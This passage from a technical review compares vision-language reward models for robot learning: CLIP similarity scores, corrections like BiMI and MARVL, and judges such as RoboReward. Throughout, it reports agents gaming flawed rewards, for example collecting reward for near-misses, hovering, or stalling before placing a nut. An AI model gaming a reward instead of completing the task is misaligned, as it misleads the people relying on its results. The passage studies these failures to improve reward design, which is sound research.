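That calculation counts everything along $d$ as signal. But $d$ contains every difference between the two pictures, whether or not it matters to the task. Take the drawer example with a goal photograph that shows the arm at the drawer. Between the first frame and the goal, the drawer's part of the embedding changes by a squared length of 0.08 and the arm's part by 0.12. Moving the arm to the drawer without shutting it therefore gives

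$$c = \frac{0.12}{0.08+0.12} = 0.6$$

or 60% of the way to the goal, the same share of the improvement as under the plain cosine. The projection would suppress a change in the lamp but leave the credit for the arm's pose untouched.

Dividing the task into stages can fix this. If the first stage ends with the arm at the drawer, the second stage starts from there and its direction mostly reflects the drawer. Zhou and colleagues use stages and move the agent to the next one when the current image's similarity to the stage's goal picture exceeds 0.997. Any state within a distance of about 0.08 from the goal picture would pass, so a near-miss that the encoder barely distinguishes from the goal could still end the stage too early.

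On expert runs, the projected score rose steadily while the plain CLIP score fluctuated. This supports the idea that changes across the path cause much of the noise. The result is weak evidence about near-misses, because the runs succeed and the direction points towards success. The paper's proof that the reward rises with progress has a similar gap, because it assumes that $c$ rises with progress on average.

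Agents trained without the projection, or without the stages, needed more experience but reached the same final success rate, so the noise slowed learning but did not stop agents from succeeding. In a separate test on opening a drawer, $\alpha = 0$ also lowered final performance, and very high values of $\alpha$ made results vary more between runs.

### Comparing the goal with wrong goals

The yes/no reward of Baumli and colleagues removes shared content by making captions compete. The probability that has to pass its threshold is

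$$p_l = \frac{\exp(\cos(f(o), h(l))/\tau)}{\sum_{l'}\exp(\cos(f(o), h(l'))/\tau)}$$

where $l$ is the goal and $l'$ runs over all the possible goals. Anything that raises or lowers every caption's similarity by the same amount cancels out. With only two captions, the ranking of images is the same as under a full-strength projection onto the line between them.

The choice of captions decides what the score can reject. Suppose that the temperature $\tau$ is 0.01, the threshold is 0.5 and the goal is "a cup on a plate". The misplaced cup scores 0.29 with this caption. If the only alternatives are "an open drawer" and "a lifted block", each at 0.20, $p_l$ is 0.9998 and the near-miss passes easily. Now add "a cup beside a plate":

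| State | "On a plate" | "Beside a plate" | $p_l$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup beside plate | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Cup on plate | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Cup on plate, dim light | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.73 |

The near-miss now fails, and both successes pass even though the dim light lowers their similarity to the goal.

This works only if the encoder responds to the preposition, and some CLIP models did not. If the model always scored "beside" higher, the success would never earn a reward, and if it always scored "on" higher, the near-miss would still earn one.

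Baumli and colleagues drew their alternatives at random from the goals the agent could achieve and kept them fixed during training. This suits the simulated phone task well, because the likely mistake is opening the wrong app and the alternatives include other apps. In the simulated home, captions about other objects help to reject the wrong object, but they probably do not help to detect a failure to lift the right one. Every agent in the study learned from the competitive score, so the results do not show how much comparing against alternatives contributed.

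### Paying less often

BiMI, the correction of Huang and colleagues, targets rewards that pile up while the agent fails. It replaces the running score with a single payment of 1 when the similarity passes a threshold $\hat q$, and then reduces the payment for instructions that seem to succeed suspiciously often:

$$r = \max\big(\mathbf{1}\{\text{score} \ge \hat q\} - p(l),\; 0\big)$$

Here $p(l)$ is the instruction's share of all threshold crossings in the previous round of training. If "climb the ladder" accounts for 40% of them, the reward for carrying it out is 0.6. With 97 equally frequent instructions, the penalty would reduce each reward by only about 0.01, so it matters mainly when a few instructions account for most of the crossings.

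The threshold is set so that 90% of recordings that fulfil their instructions pass. This limits false negatives but not false positives. Suppose successes score anywhere from 0.27 to 0.31 with equal probability. The threshold is then 0.274, and the misplaced cup passes at 0.29. Giving the reward only once prevents the agent from collecting that score for fifty steps, but the agent still gets as much reward for reaching the near-miss as for finishing the task.

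The agents' scores in the three games, with the earlier results for comparison, were:

| Added rewards | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R, threshold and single payment | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| Pixl2R, full BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 7.95 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| ELLM-, threshold and single payment | 0.151 | 29.7 | 11.1 |
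| ELLM-, full BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.42 |
| DEIR (exploration) alone | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R, full BiMI, and DEIR | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM-, full BiMI, and DEIR | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

The Minigrid results most clearly support the idea that surplus rewards hurt performance. With the same encoder, adding a threshold and giving the reward only once more than doubled Pixl2R's score, raising it above that of the agent with no added reward. The experiment did not test the two changes separately, so either could be responsible.

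In Montezuma's Revenge, BiMI on its own made little difference, which Huang and colleagues attribute to it giving the agent few rewards to follow. Combining it with DEIR raised the score by more than half over DEIR alone. This game also provides direct evidence on false positives. They made up a smaller proportion of the rewards, the rewards clustered at key locations, and agents received very little for falling off cliffs.

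In Crafter, however, the frequency penalty lowered the score because an agent has to repeat some tasks, such as drinking water, to survive. Even the best agent with BiMI scored a third below DEIR alone. Huang and colleagues mostly compare BiMI with uncorrected similarity rewards, which makes it look better than comparing it with no similarity reward would. Compared with DEIR alone, adding BiMI clearly helped in Montezuma's Revenge, made little difference in Minigrid and hurt performance in Crafter.

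False negatives also add up over longer tasks. The threshold is set to miss up to about one success in ten. At that rate, an agent that completed ten instructions, with one independent chance to be rewarded for each, would receive all ten rewards only 35% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues claim that BiMI "has not effectively solved the false positive problem". They did not include it in their experiments, so the Crafter results are better support for the claim than anything in their own paper. Their alternative is a soft threshold:

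$$r = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\kappa(\tilde r - \theta)}}$$

where $\tilde r$ is the projected similarity, $\kappa = 100$ sets the steepness, and $\theta$ is higher than 97% of the scores from the first 10,000 steps. During those steps the agent acts at random. So BiMI sets its threshold by what successes score, and MARVL by what aimless behaviour scores.

Neither method uses near-misses to set the threshold. A random agent rarely gets as far as putting a cup beside a plate, so the threshold may well end up below the near-miss's score. With $\theta = 0.28$, for example, the misplaced cup's score rises from 0.29 to 0.73 and the success's from 0.31 to 0.95, which widens the margin from 0.02 to 0.22. But the starting scene's score falls from 0.24 to 0.02. If a failed attempt returns the agent to that scene, the rule from the hovering example implies that the agent needs a success rate of 76% before an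 attempt is worthwhile, up from 71% with the original scores. With $\theta = 0.30$, it would need only 37%.

Zhou and colleagues found that removing the soft threshold slowed learning on a door-opening task and made performance collapse on a button-pressing task. On an expert's run, the threshold also suppressed false activations in the early steps. Small unearned rewards were evidently part of the problem in these tasks. The robot also learned successfully, though less consistently, with two other filters: a moving average and a Kalman filter, which estimates a steady signal from noisy readings.

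### Going back to the patch features

None of these corrections can restore what pooling has discarded. Kang and colleagues avoid the pooled embedding by computing a Dense Cosine Similarity Map, a table with one entry for each combination of word and patch:

$$M_{ij} = \cos(w_i, p_j)$$

where $w_i$ is the vector of a word or part of a word and $p_j$ that of a patch. A small convolutional network with two layers turns the table into a score. Kang and colleagues report consistent gains over CLIP-type models on tests of attributes, positions and negation. In six examples that they use as an illustration, CLIP preferred the wrong caption five times and the new score never did.

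The spatial moment of Mostajabdaveh and Zhou needs no training. It gives each patch a horizontal coordinate $x_j$, from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right, and weights the patch vectors by it:

$$X = \text{normalise}\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_j x_j\,p_j\Big)$$

For "a cup to the left of a plate", the altered score adds $\lambda\,X\cdot(t_{\text{plate}} - t_{\text{cup}})$ to the usual similarity, where $X$ is a moment for horizontal position, $t$ is the embedding of an object's name, and $\lambda$ is a weight. Another moment does the same for vertical position.

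In an example with three patches at −1, 0 and 1, the cup's match scores are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and the plate's are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. Before normalisation, the cup's moment is (−0.3 + 0.1)/3 = −0.067 and the plate's is +0.067, which gives a score of 0.133. Swapping the objects changes the score to −0.133. A plain average over the patches is the same for both arrangements, at 0.167 for each object.

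On the ordinary photographs from the earlier ranking test, the moment raised the share of correct left-right rankings from 51–53% to 81–96%, depending on the encoder. For above and below, the share reached 78–93%. A harder test required ranking one correct photograph above 20 others that showed the same kinds of object in the reverse arrangement. For left and right, success rose from about 5%, which is chance, to 37–75%. So the patch features contain the relation in ordinary photographs too.

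How the patches are read also matters. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou trained a small attention network to read them. It scored at least 98% on new pictures of the kind it had trained on, but on the What's Up photographs, 29 of 30 versions scored between 45% and 59%. Passing each patch through CLIP's final layers also failed. For one encoder, a moment computed this way was right 13% of the time, because the matches tended to appear in the background instead of on the object. With patch vectors derived from the encoder's own pooling step, it was right 77% of the time.

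Using the moment also requires specifying which object should be where. With the two objects and the relation supplied, average left-right accuracy was 87%. When a program had to extract them from freely worded sentences, it succeeded for only 37% of the sentences, and accuracy fell to 63%. This is a minor obstacle for a robot with a fixed list of tasks, since someone can enter the objects by hand. A table with several plates would be harder to handle, because the method assigns each named object a single average position.

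### Retraining the encoder to ignore the camera

The retrained encoder of Zhou and colleagues, whose score stayed steady when the camera switched, can show whether sensitivity to viewpoint also held agents back. Its training used 500 Meta-World images that show the same scenes from several cameras. One encoder produces a scene code and another a view code, and a decoder has to draw a scene from a given camera using the scene code from another camera and the view code from another scene. An additional term penalises differences between the scene codes of the same scene:

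$$1 - \cos\big(E_s(o^{m}),\, E_s(o^{n})\big)$$

where $m$ and $n$ are two cameras. After about two hours of training, only the scene encoder remains in use.

After retraining, CLIP's embeddings grouped by task instead of by camera, and agents learned better than with the original encoder. Zhou and colleagues then tested both encoders in Panda-Gym, a simulator with a different robot, without further retraining. Agents using the retrained encoder still had high success rates, while those using the original did much worse. Camera sensitivity is a plausible explanation, but the 500 images may also have adapted CLIP to simulated scenes in general. Retraining on 500 images from a single camera would separate the two explanations.

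One part of the training could even favour near-misses. It aligns the scene codes with text by pulling each image towards its task's instruction. The images come from random behaviour, so most drawer images presumably show a drawer that the robot has not opened. Pulling them towards "open the drawer" teaches the encoder to recognise the task rather than whether it is complete. Reconstructing the scene works against this, because the code has to record where things are, but the published reconstructions lose fine detail.

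### What happened when agents optimised the corrected scores

MARVL combines the retrained encoder, the stages, the projection and the soft threshold. Zhou and colleagues tested it on eight Meta-World tasks, including pushing an object, pressing a button, opening a door and closing a window, with five training runs per task. The agents read the simulator's state directly, so only the reward depended on images. They also received a task reward for success, and the similarity reward had a weight of 0.05. An agent could therefore earn at most 0.05 per step from MARVL for a near-miss.

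MARVL learned faster and succeeded more often than LIV, FuRL and a simplified version of FuRL on all eight tasks. It matched the simulator's handmade dense reward on pressing a button and closing a window, and beat it on pushing and on opening a door. Fu and colleagues' agent had stopped without moving the handle in the window and door tasks. So a reward based on similarity can get a robot past those near-misses, at least when combined with a task reward and pictures of the intermediate stages. This result is for the whole method, so it does not show which part made the difference.

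The corrections differ in how far agents have tested them:

| Correction | Agents trained on it? | Comparison without it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-baseline regularization | On CartPole and MountainCar | Various strengths, most successful |
| R3M score with the first frame | For pretraining only | Exploration alone did as well or worse |
| MARVL's projection | Yes | Slower learning |
| Competition between captions | Yes | None |
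| BiMI | Yes | Worse in two games, mixed in Crafter |
| MARVL's soft threshold | Yes | Slower or unstable learning |
| MARVL's retrained encoder | Yes | Worse performance |
| Dense Cosine Similarity Maps | No | |
| Spatial moment | No | |

The two methods that read the patch features have thus only scored existing pictures. An agent might exploit the spatial moment quite easily, because the score for "left of" probably keeps rising as the cup moves further left, even beyond the useful area of the table. The problem is worse for "on", because the nearest relation the moment can express is "above". In a side view, a cup held high over the plate would probably outscore one resting on it.

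## Comparisons with reward models that do not rely on similarity

Comparing similarity-based rewards with generative judges, and with networks trained to turn visual features into a reward, can help show whether near-misses score high because of the cosine or because the task is judged from images. Models that don't compute a cosine should make fewer of these errors if the cosine is the cause, but will still make them if the cause is judging from images. In principle, both kinds of model can use differences that pooling or the cosine would lose, but neither can recover a difference that the image doesn't show.

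### Full marks for a toy in mid-air

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker et al., 2026) reports several errors by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a generative judge that Google DeepMind trained for robotics. The judge scored videos of a real robot's attempts at tasks from 1 to 5. It gave 5 to an attempt to put a toy monkey on a yellow towel, although the last frame shows the gripper still holding the monkey above the towel. It also gave 5 to an attempt to open a drawer, although the gripper fell to one side of the handle and the drawer stayed shut. An attempt that did open the drawer got 2.

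When asked to describe these videos, the model named the objects correctly, down to the label on a can of green beans. But it wrongly reported that the fingers closed around the drawer handle and that the gripper lowered the toy onto the towel. It seems to fill in how such attempts usually end. The descriptions came from a separate request, so they may not explain the scores, and three selected videos can't show how common the errors are.

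Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained an agent to put a nut on a peg with a simulated robot arm. Its only reward was a yes or no at every step from Qwen3-VL-8B, a general vision-language model. The agent collected more and more reward but never got the nut onto the peg. The model often output yes while the robot was still picking up the nut. So an agent can stall before reaching the goal even when its reward doesn't use similarity, much like the similarity-trained agents that stopped short of the door handle.

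### Making failures out of successes

Most robot recordings show successes, so a reward model trained on them sees few examples of failure. Lee and colleagues made failures out of successful videos in two ways. The first, relabelling, pairs a video with a different instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial success under "place pepper in the shelf" and a complete failure under "clean the pot on the stove". The second, clipping, cuts the video off before the task is finished. Language models wrote the new instructions and rejected examples whose scores did not fit. The researchers then trained two sizes of Qwen3-VL on 45,072 scored examples, which also included real failures.

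Clipping is closer to an agent's situation because the instruction stays the same while the state varies. Relabelling mainly trains the judge to take the instruction into account.

The RoboReward paper tested 22 models on 2,831 real-robot examples with human-checked scores. The larger RoboReward model was off by 0.665 points on average, GPT-5 mini by 0.691 and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 by 0.906. These averages don't show whether a model scored too high or too low, and the paper gives no separate figure for near-misses.

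When the smaller model was trained without the manufactured failures, its error rose from 0.845 to 1.450. This is weaker evidence for them than it looks, because most of the videos come from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of successful demonstrations. If all of those have a score of 5 in training, the model can learn to give 5 to anything from that collection, including the relabelled and clipped videos in the test. The other source, RoboArena, contains real attempts that people scored, and the error there was 0.797 without the manufactured failures and 0.806 with them. The manufactured failures therefore made no real difference to how well the model judged natural failures, at least when its training already included some from the same source.

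The scoring rules also treat letting go as a detail. Failing to release an object counts as a "minor" fault, worth a 4, and the prompt for writing the middle-scoring instructions forbids wording about releasing the gripper. Suppose that a judge applies these rules perfectly. A robot that keeps holding the toy on the towel gets 4, and one that knocks it off while letting go gets 1. By the rule from the hovering example, letting go is worthwhile only if it works more than

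$$\frac{4-1}{5-1} = 75\%$$

of the time.

In spite of this, RoboReward worked fairly well on a real robot arm. Lee and colleagues improved an existing policy with rewards from three sources and tested each result 20 times:

| Source of reward | Toy on towel | Drawer open |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward, larger model | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

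In the toy task, Gemini gave the maximum score for hovering, and its rewards added only one success in 20 trials. False positives are a likely cause of this small gain, but the study does not count how many Gemini gave during training.

### Rewriting the judge's instructions

Gumbsch and colleagues left the judge as it was and searched for a better instruction. Their method, Demo2Reward, starts from a few successful demonstrations and cuts each one off at every step, so that most clips show an unfinished task. A second model looks at the clips that the judge got wrong and proposes a new wording. The new wording stays if it increases

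$$\text{TNR} + 0.01\,\text{TPR}$$

where TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the judge rejects and TPR the share of finished clips that it accepts. Rewarding one more unfinished clip in a hundred therefore costs as much as missing every success. The table gives the share of clips that the judge rewarded before and after the search:

| Task | Unfinished, before | Unfinished, after | Finished, before | Finished, after |
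|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can into container | 26.1% | 0% | 100% | 68.8% |
| Nut onto peg | 5.3% | 0% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
| Square nut onto square peg | 1.4% | 0% | 33.3% | 6.7% |
| Pull box with stick | 0% | 0% | 0% | 41.3% |

The second row partly explains why the agent never got the nut onto the peg. The judge had a false-positive rate of only 5.3%, but it rewarded unfinished clips about nine times as often as finished ones.

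With the new wordings, the judge still missed between 31% and 93% of the finished clips, but agents learned better from it, and their success rates in Meta-World rose by up to 40%. This fits the narrower conclusion from Huang and colleagues' experiments that false positives do more harm than false negatives when the agent has another way to find the goal. Here, the agents could also learn from demonstrations.

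The zeros in the table are weaker evidence than they look, because they come from the same clips that the search used to choose the wording. Those clips were cut from three successful runs per task, so they include a nut on its way to the peg but not a nut that the robot has dropped beside it.

Some of the new wordings describe near-misses well. Under the one for the square nut, the judge must answer no if the nut is "floating above" the peg, only partly on it or still touching the gripper. Others fit the judge's perception more than the task. For closing a box, one wording has the judge check whether the box is off the table and has a green dot visible on top, without mentioning the cover. Agents trained with alternative wordings did about equally well, so a judge can give useful rewards for the wrong reasons. Gumbsch and colleagues acknowledge that a wording may fit the demonstrations too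 closely and fail if the visual conditions change.

They also tested the method on a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot. The agent did as well as one trained on a hand-written success test. But that test only checks the gripper's position, to within 2.5 cm sideways and 3.5 cm in height. A lid held slightly above the pot could pass, so this result provides little evidence about hovering.

### Adding recorded failures

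Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, blame such errors on a shortage of recorded failures. They tested three reward models on human-ranked RoboArena attempts at the same task. GVL uses a general vision-language model, here GPT-5, to estimate how complete the task is in each frame. Dopamine is a vision-language model further trained on robot data. ReWiND, the model from the camera and lighting tests, learns from successful runs and altered copies of them.

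The models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% for using tools. Guessing would give 50% in both cases. In one video, a robot pours nuts from a cup and some land beside the plate, but the rewards from GVL and ReWiND keep rising.

Part of the disagreement may arise because Tian and colleagues rank attempts by the sum of the rewards over all frames. Suppose one robot gets close to the goal in 10 frames, then hovers there for 40 frames at a reward of 0.9 without finishing, while another progresses steadily and finishes at frame 50. The first robot's rewards total about 41 and the second's about 25, so the failed attempt ranks higher even if the model scored every frame sensibly.

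The researchers tested whether failure data helps by adding examples of failures to GVL's prompt. Written descriptions of typical failures made little difference. Adding videos of failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and pushing. Accuracy improved by about 10% on pouring and tool use, but only when the examples also included a reward for every frame. These rewards came from GVL rather than from hand labelling. GVL produced ten sets of rewards for a pair of attempts, and the researchers kept one that ranked the pair as people had.

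A verbal warning that robots sometimes fail to let go therefore seems to help much less than a video of that failure. But the examples came from the same tasks as the test videos, and all three conditions added only failures, so some of the gain may come from having any example of the scene, whether or not it shows a failure.

*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger test because the researchers retrained Robometer, the progress estimator from the camera tests. Robometer can learn progress directly from successful runs, where progress rises from 0 to 1. Failed runs have no such labels, so the researchers use them to train the model to pick the better of two videos. It also trains on videos paired with the wrong instruction and on videos that partly run backwards.

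The researchers removed these ingredients and tested the results on 976 new recordings from three institutions:

| Training | Steady rise on successful runs | Ranking of runs by quality | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Comparisons added, no failed runs | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Failed runs added | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The first two columns of results are correlations, where 1 is best. The last column is the average difference in final reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. That difference quadrupled, while the rise on successful runs hardly changed. This is direct evidence that a reward curve can look excellent on successful recordings and still barely distinguish success from failure. Most of the gain came from learning to compare videos, before any failed runs were used, so the shortage of failures is only part of the problem.

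The difference also affects robot training. In a task to put a bowl on a table, a robot's success rate rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with the smaller RoboReward model. RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the robot had picked up the wrong object. Robometer can make this error too. *CriticHack* found that it scored wrong-object attempts higher than real successes.

### A trained reader on frozen features

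The models so far differ from a similarity score in almost every respect, including size and training data. *Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) is a more informative comparison because it keeps a frozen image encoder, DINOv3, and replaces only the cosine with a small trained network. The network takes the encoder's patch features and an embedding of the instruction as input.

The network takes two camera views, each 512 pixels wide and divided into a 32 by 32 grid of patches. It reduces each patch vector from 384 numbers to four but keeps the patches in their places, which preserves information about where things are. With the same framing, the 2 cm peg from the Reward-Zero test would be about 16 pixels wide, the width of one patch, instead of 7 pixels wide in a 32-pixel patch.

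For training, they took pairs of states from the same task in Meta-World or a simulated cube-picking task. The simulator's own reward determines which state is better. If the network gives the states scores $s_0$ and $s_1$, its loss is

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-y(s_0-s_1)/\tau}\right)$$

where $y$ is 1 if the first state is better and −1 if the second is, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss responds. Only the difference between the scores matters, so the training works directly on the margin.

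The data include states in which the robot has just undone its own success, because its control program switches to random actions once the task is complete. The network ranked more than 80% of pairs correctly when their true rewards differed by between 0.06 and 0.7 of the normalised range. Accuracy dropped for larger differences, which one would expect to be easier. Krack and colleagues attribute this to states that look alike but have very different rewards. For example, the network cannot find the exact frame in which an object slips out of the gripper.

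So a frozen encoder's patch features contain enough information to rank most of these states, and a small network can learn to use it. But near-misses were still hard to rank, even with two cameras and near-misses in the training data. The accuracies are also for the best camera and wording on each task, and they don't measure how much the trained network added, because a raw similarity score might also rank many of the pairs correctly.

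### Similarity and judges on the same tasks

Few studies directly compare a similarity score with a generative judge. Gumbsch and colleagues come closest, using the same agents and demonstrations on four Meta-World tasks and changing only the source of the reward. One source was RoboCLIP, which here scored the similarity between videos of the agent and of a demonstration. The others were GVL, RoboReward and the yes/no judge with its original instruction.

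Only GVL and the yes/no judge produced any success, and far less than the true reward did. RoboCLIP, which scores similarity, failed, but so did RoboReward, a judge trained on thousands of manufactured near-misses. Using a judge instead of a similarity score therefore did not guarantee success in this experiment. Gumbsch and colleagues suspect that RoboReward's training on real robots did not carry over to the simulator.

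RoboCLIP may also have failed because of the scale of its scores. Its raw scores for successful videos of the same task differed by a factor of up to 1,000, so the researchers rescaled them and capped them at the 95th percentile of scores from the demonstrations. A near-miss that scores above the cap gets the same reward as a success. The experiment measures the agents' success, not their scores at near-misses, so it cannot distinguish this explanation from a poor embedding.

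In a second comparison, Liang and colleagues used the models to choose training data instead of to reward an agent. They searched unlabelled robot recordings for the 100 segments that best matched an instruction, using Robometer, RoboReward, the CLIP-type encoder SigLIP and a method built for retrieval, and then trained robots on the segments each one chose. Robots trained on Robometer's segments succeeded in 65% and 70% of trials on two tasks, stirring a pot and opening a drawer. Robots trained on segments from any of the others succeeded in at most 15%.

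The other methods did find many segments of the right task, but according to Liang and colleagues, they also picked more failed and clumsy attempts. SigLIP's errors are what one would expect of an encoder that recognises pots and drawers but is much less sensitive to whether the drawer is open. RoboReward had the same problem, though, so this result doesn't show that similarity is the cause either.

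Neither comparison counts near-misses. A direct test would give both kinds of model the same pairs of images, such as a cup on a plate and the same cup beside the plate, and count how often each rates the failure higher. The judge should also score the images one at a time, since an agent's reward normally depends on one state, not a choice between two.

### Contact and grip

In many of the errors above, a person can see what the model got wrong, because the drawer is shut, the toy is in the air or there are nuts on the table. Tian and colleagues argue that limited sensing cannot explain all of the errors, because people judged the same attempts accurately without measuring forces. The people who ranked the RoboArena attempts had also set the tasks, so they may have watched some attempts in person, but the errors in the clearest examples are visible on video alone.

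Other conditions can't be seen on camera. Liang and colleagues point out that Robometer has no access to contact forces, grasp stability or how far an object gives under pressure, and may miss failures caused by these until they become visible. For example, a loose grip can look the same as a firm one until the object falls. When a robot dropped a marker near a pen holder, Robometer's estimate fell sharply. RoboReward's stayed high, which was an avoidable error because the fall was on camera.

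Sometimes the robot can make the condition visible. The wording that Demo2Reward found for the can requires it to sit stably in the container with the gripper clear of it and no longer moving. Once the gripper has let go, a badly placed can may tip over in view of the camera. To make a grasp visible, the robot has to keep hold of the block and lift it.
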